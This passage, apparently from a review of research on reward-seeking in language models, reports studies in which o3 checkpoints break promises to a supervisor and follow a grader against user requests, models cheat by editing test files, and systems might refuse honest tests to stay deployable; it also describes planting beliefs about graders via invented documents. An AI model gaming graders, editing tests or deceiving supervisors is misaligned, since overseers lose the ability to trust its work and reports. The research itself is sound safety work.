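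The evidence has limits. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during the same part of training, and the post says that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether the published transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they show. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a separate test in which the released version of o3 scored lower than two versions saved during the earlier training. Safety training probably explains at least part of that difference, but it may have hidden the tendency instead of removing it.

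### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

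The researchers trained two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 20 million tokens per copy. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model responds. The researchers used this method instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might recognise the test. In one transcript, a model said it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

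Suppose 90% of the first copy's programs use a style when the grader prefers it, and 30% of the second copy's programs use it when the users prefer it. The gap is then 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't work, because a model might infer that users want the same thing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

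They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two. Gaps between users, leadership and European law changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

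Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. In the documents, the grader had one preference and OpenAI's leadership had the opposite one. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
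|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership didn't. In a second test, about falsifying reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

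Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

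These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes is rewarded. But the evidence on how this changes during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although those changes could explain the trend only if they affected early and late versions differently.

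The results also don't meet Turner's standard. A model that breaks a promise to finish its task isn't giving up the task for reward, and following a grader's preferences isn't the same as tampering with the reward signal. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but data visible to the model showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 ignored the user's request. Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts as striking examples, so this one doesn't show how often such choices occur.

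### Other goals that training could favour

A model that follows its grader may aim at approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. The method of Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that "reward" could refer to several goals that training might favour equally.

A system could aim at the total reward for an episode or at the return that follows a single action. In the small task with a discount factor of 0.2, Right followed by Go has a total reward of 4 but a return of 0.8, while Left has a total reward and a return of 1. A system aiming at the highest total reward would go Right, and one aiming at the highest return for its first action would go Left. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end, without discounting, so the two goals would lead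 to the same behaviour.

A system might also aim to be the version its developers deploy. It would then give up reward whenever doing so made deployment more likely.

Redwood Research suggests looking for reward-seeking with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training inside an isolated computer. A system that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if its developers then decide not to deploy it. But the system may not believe the offer, and a system that wants to be deployed would have a reason to refuse it. Training systems to pass the test might only teach them to distrust it, or might replace reward-seeking systems with ones whose goals are harder to detect.
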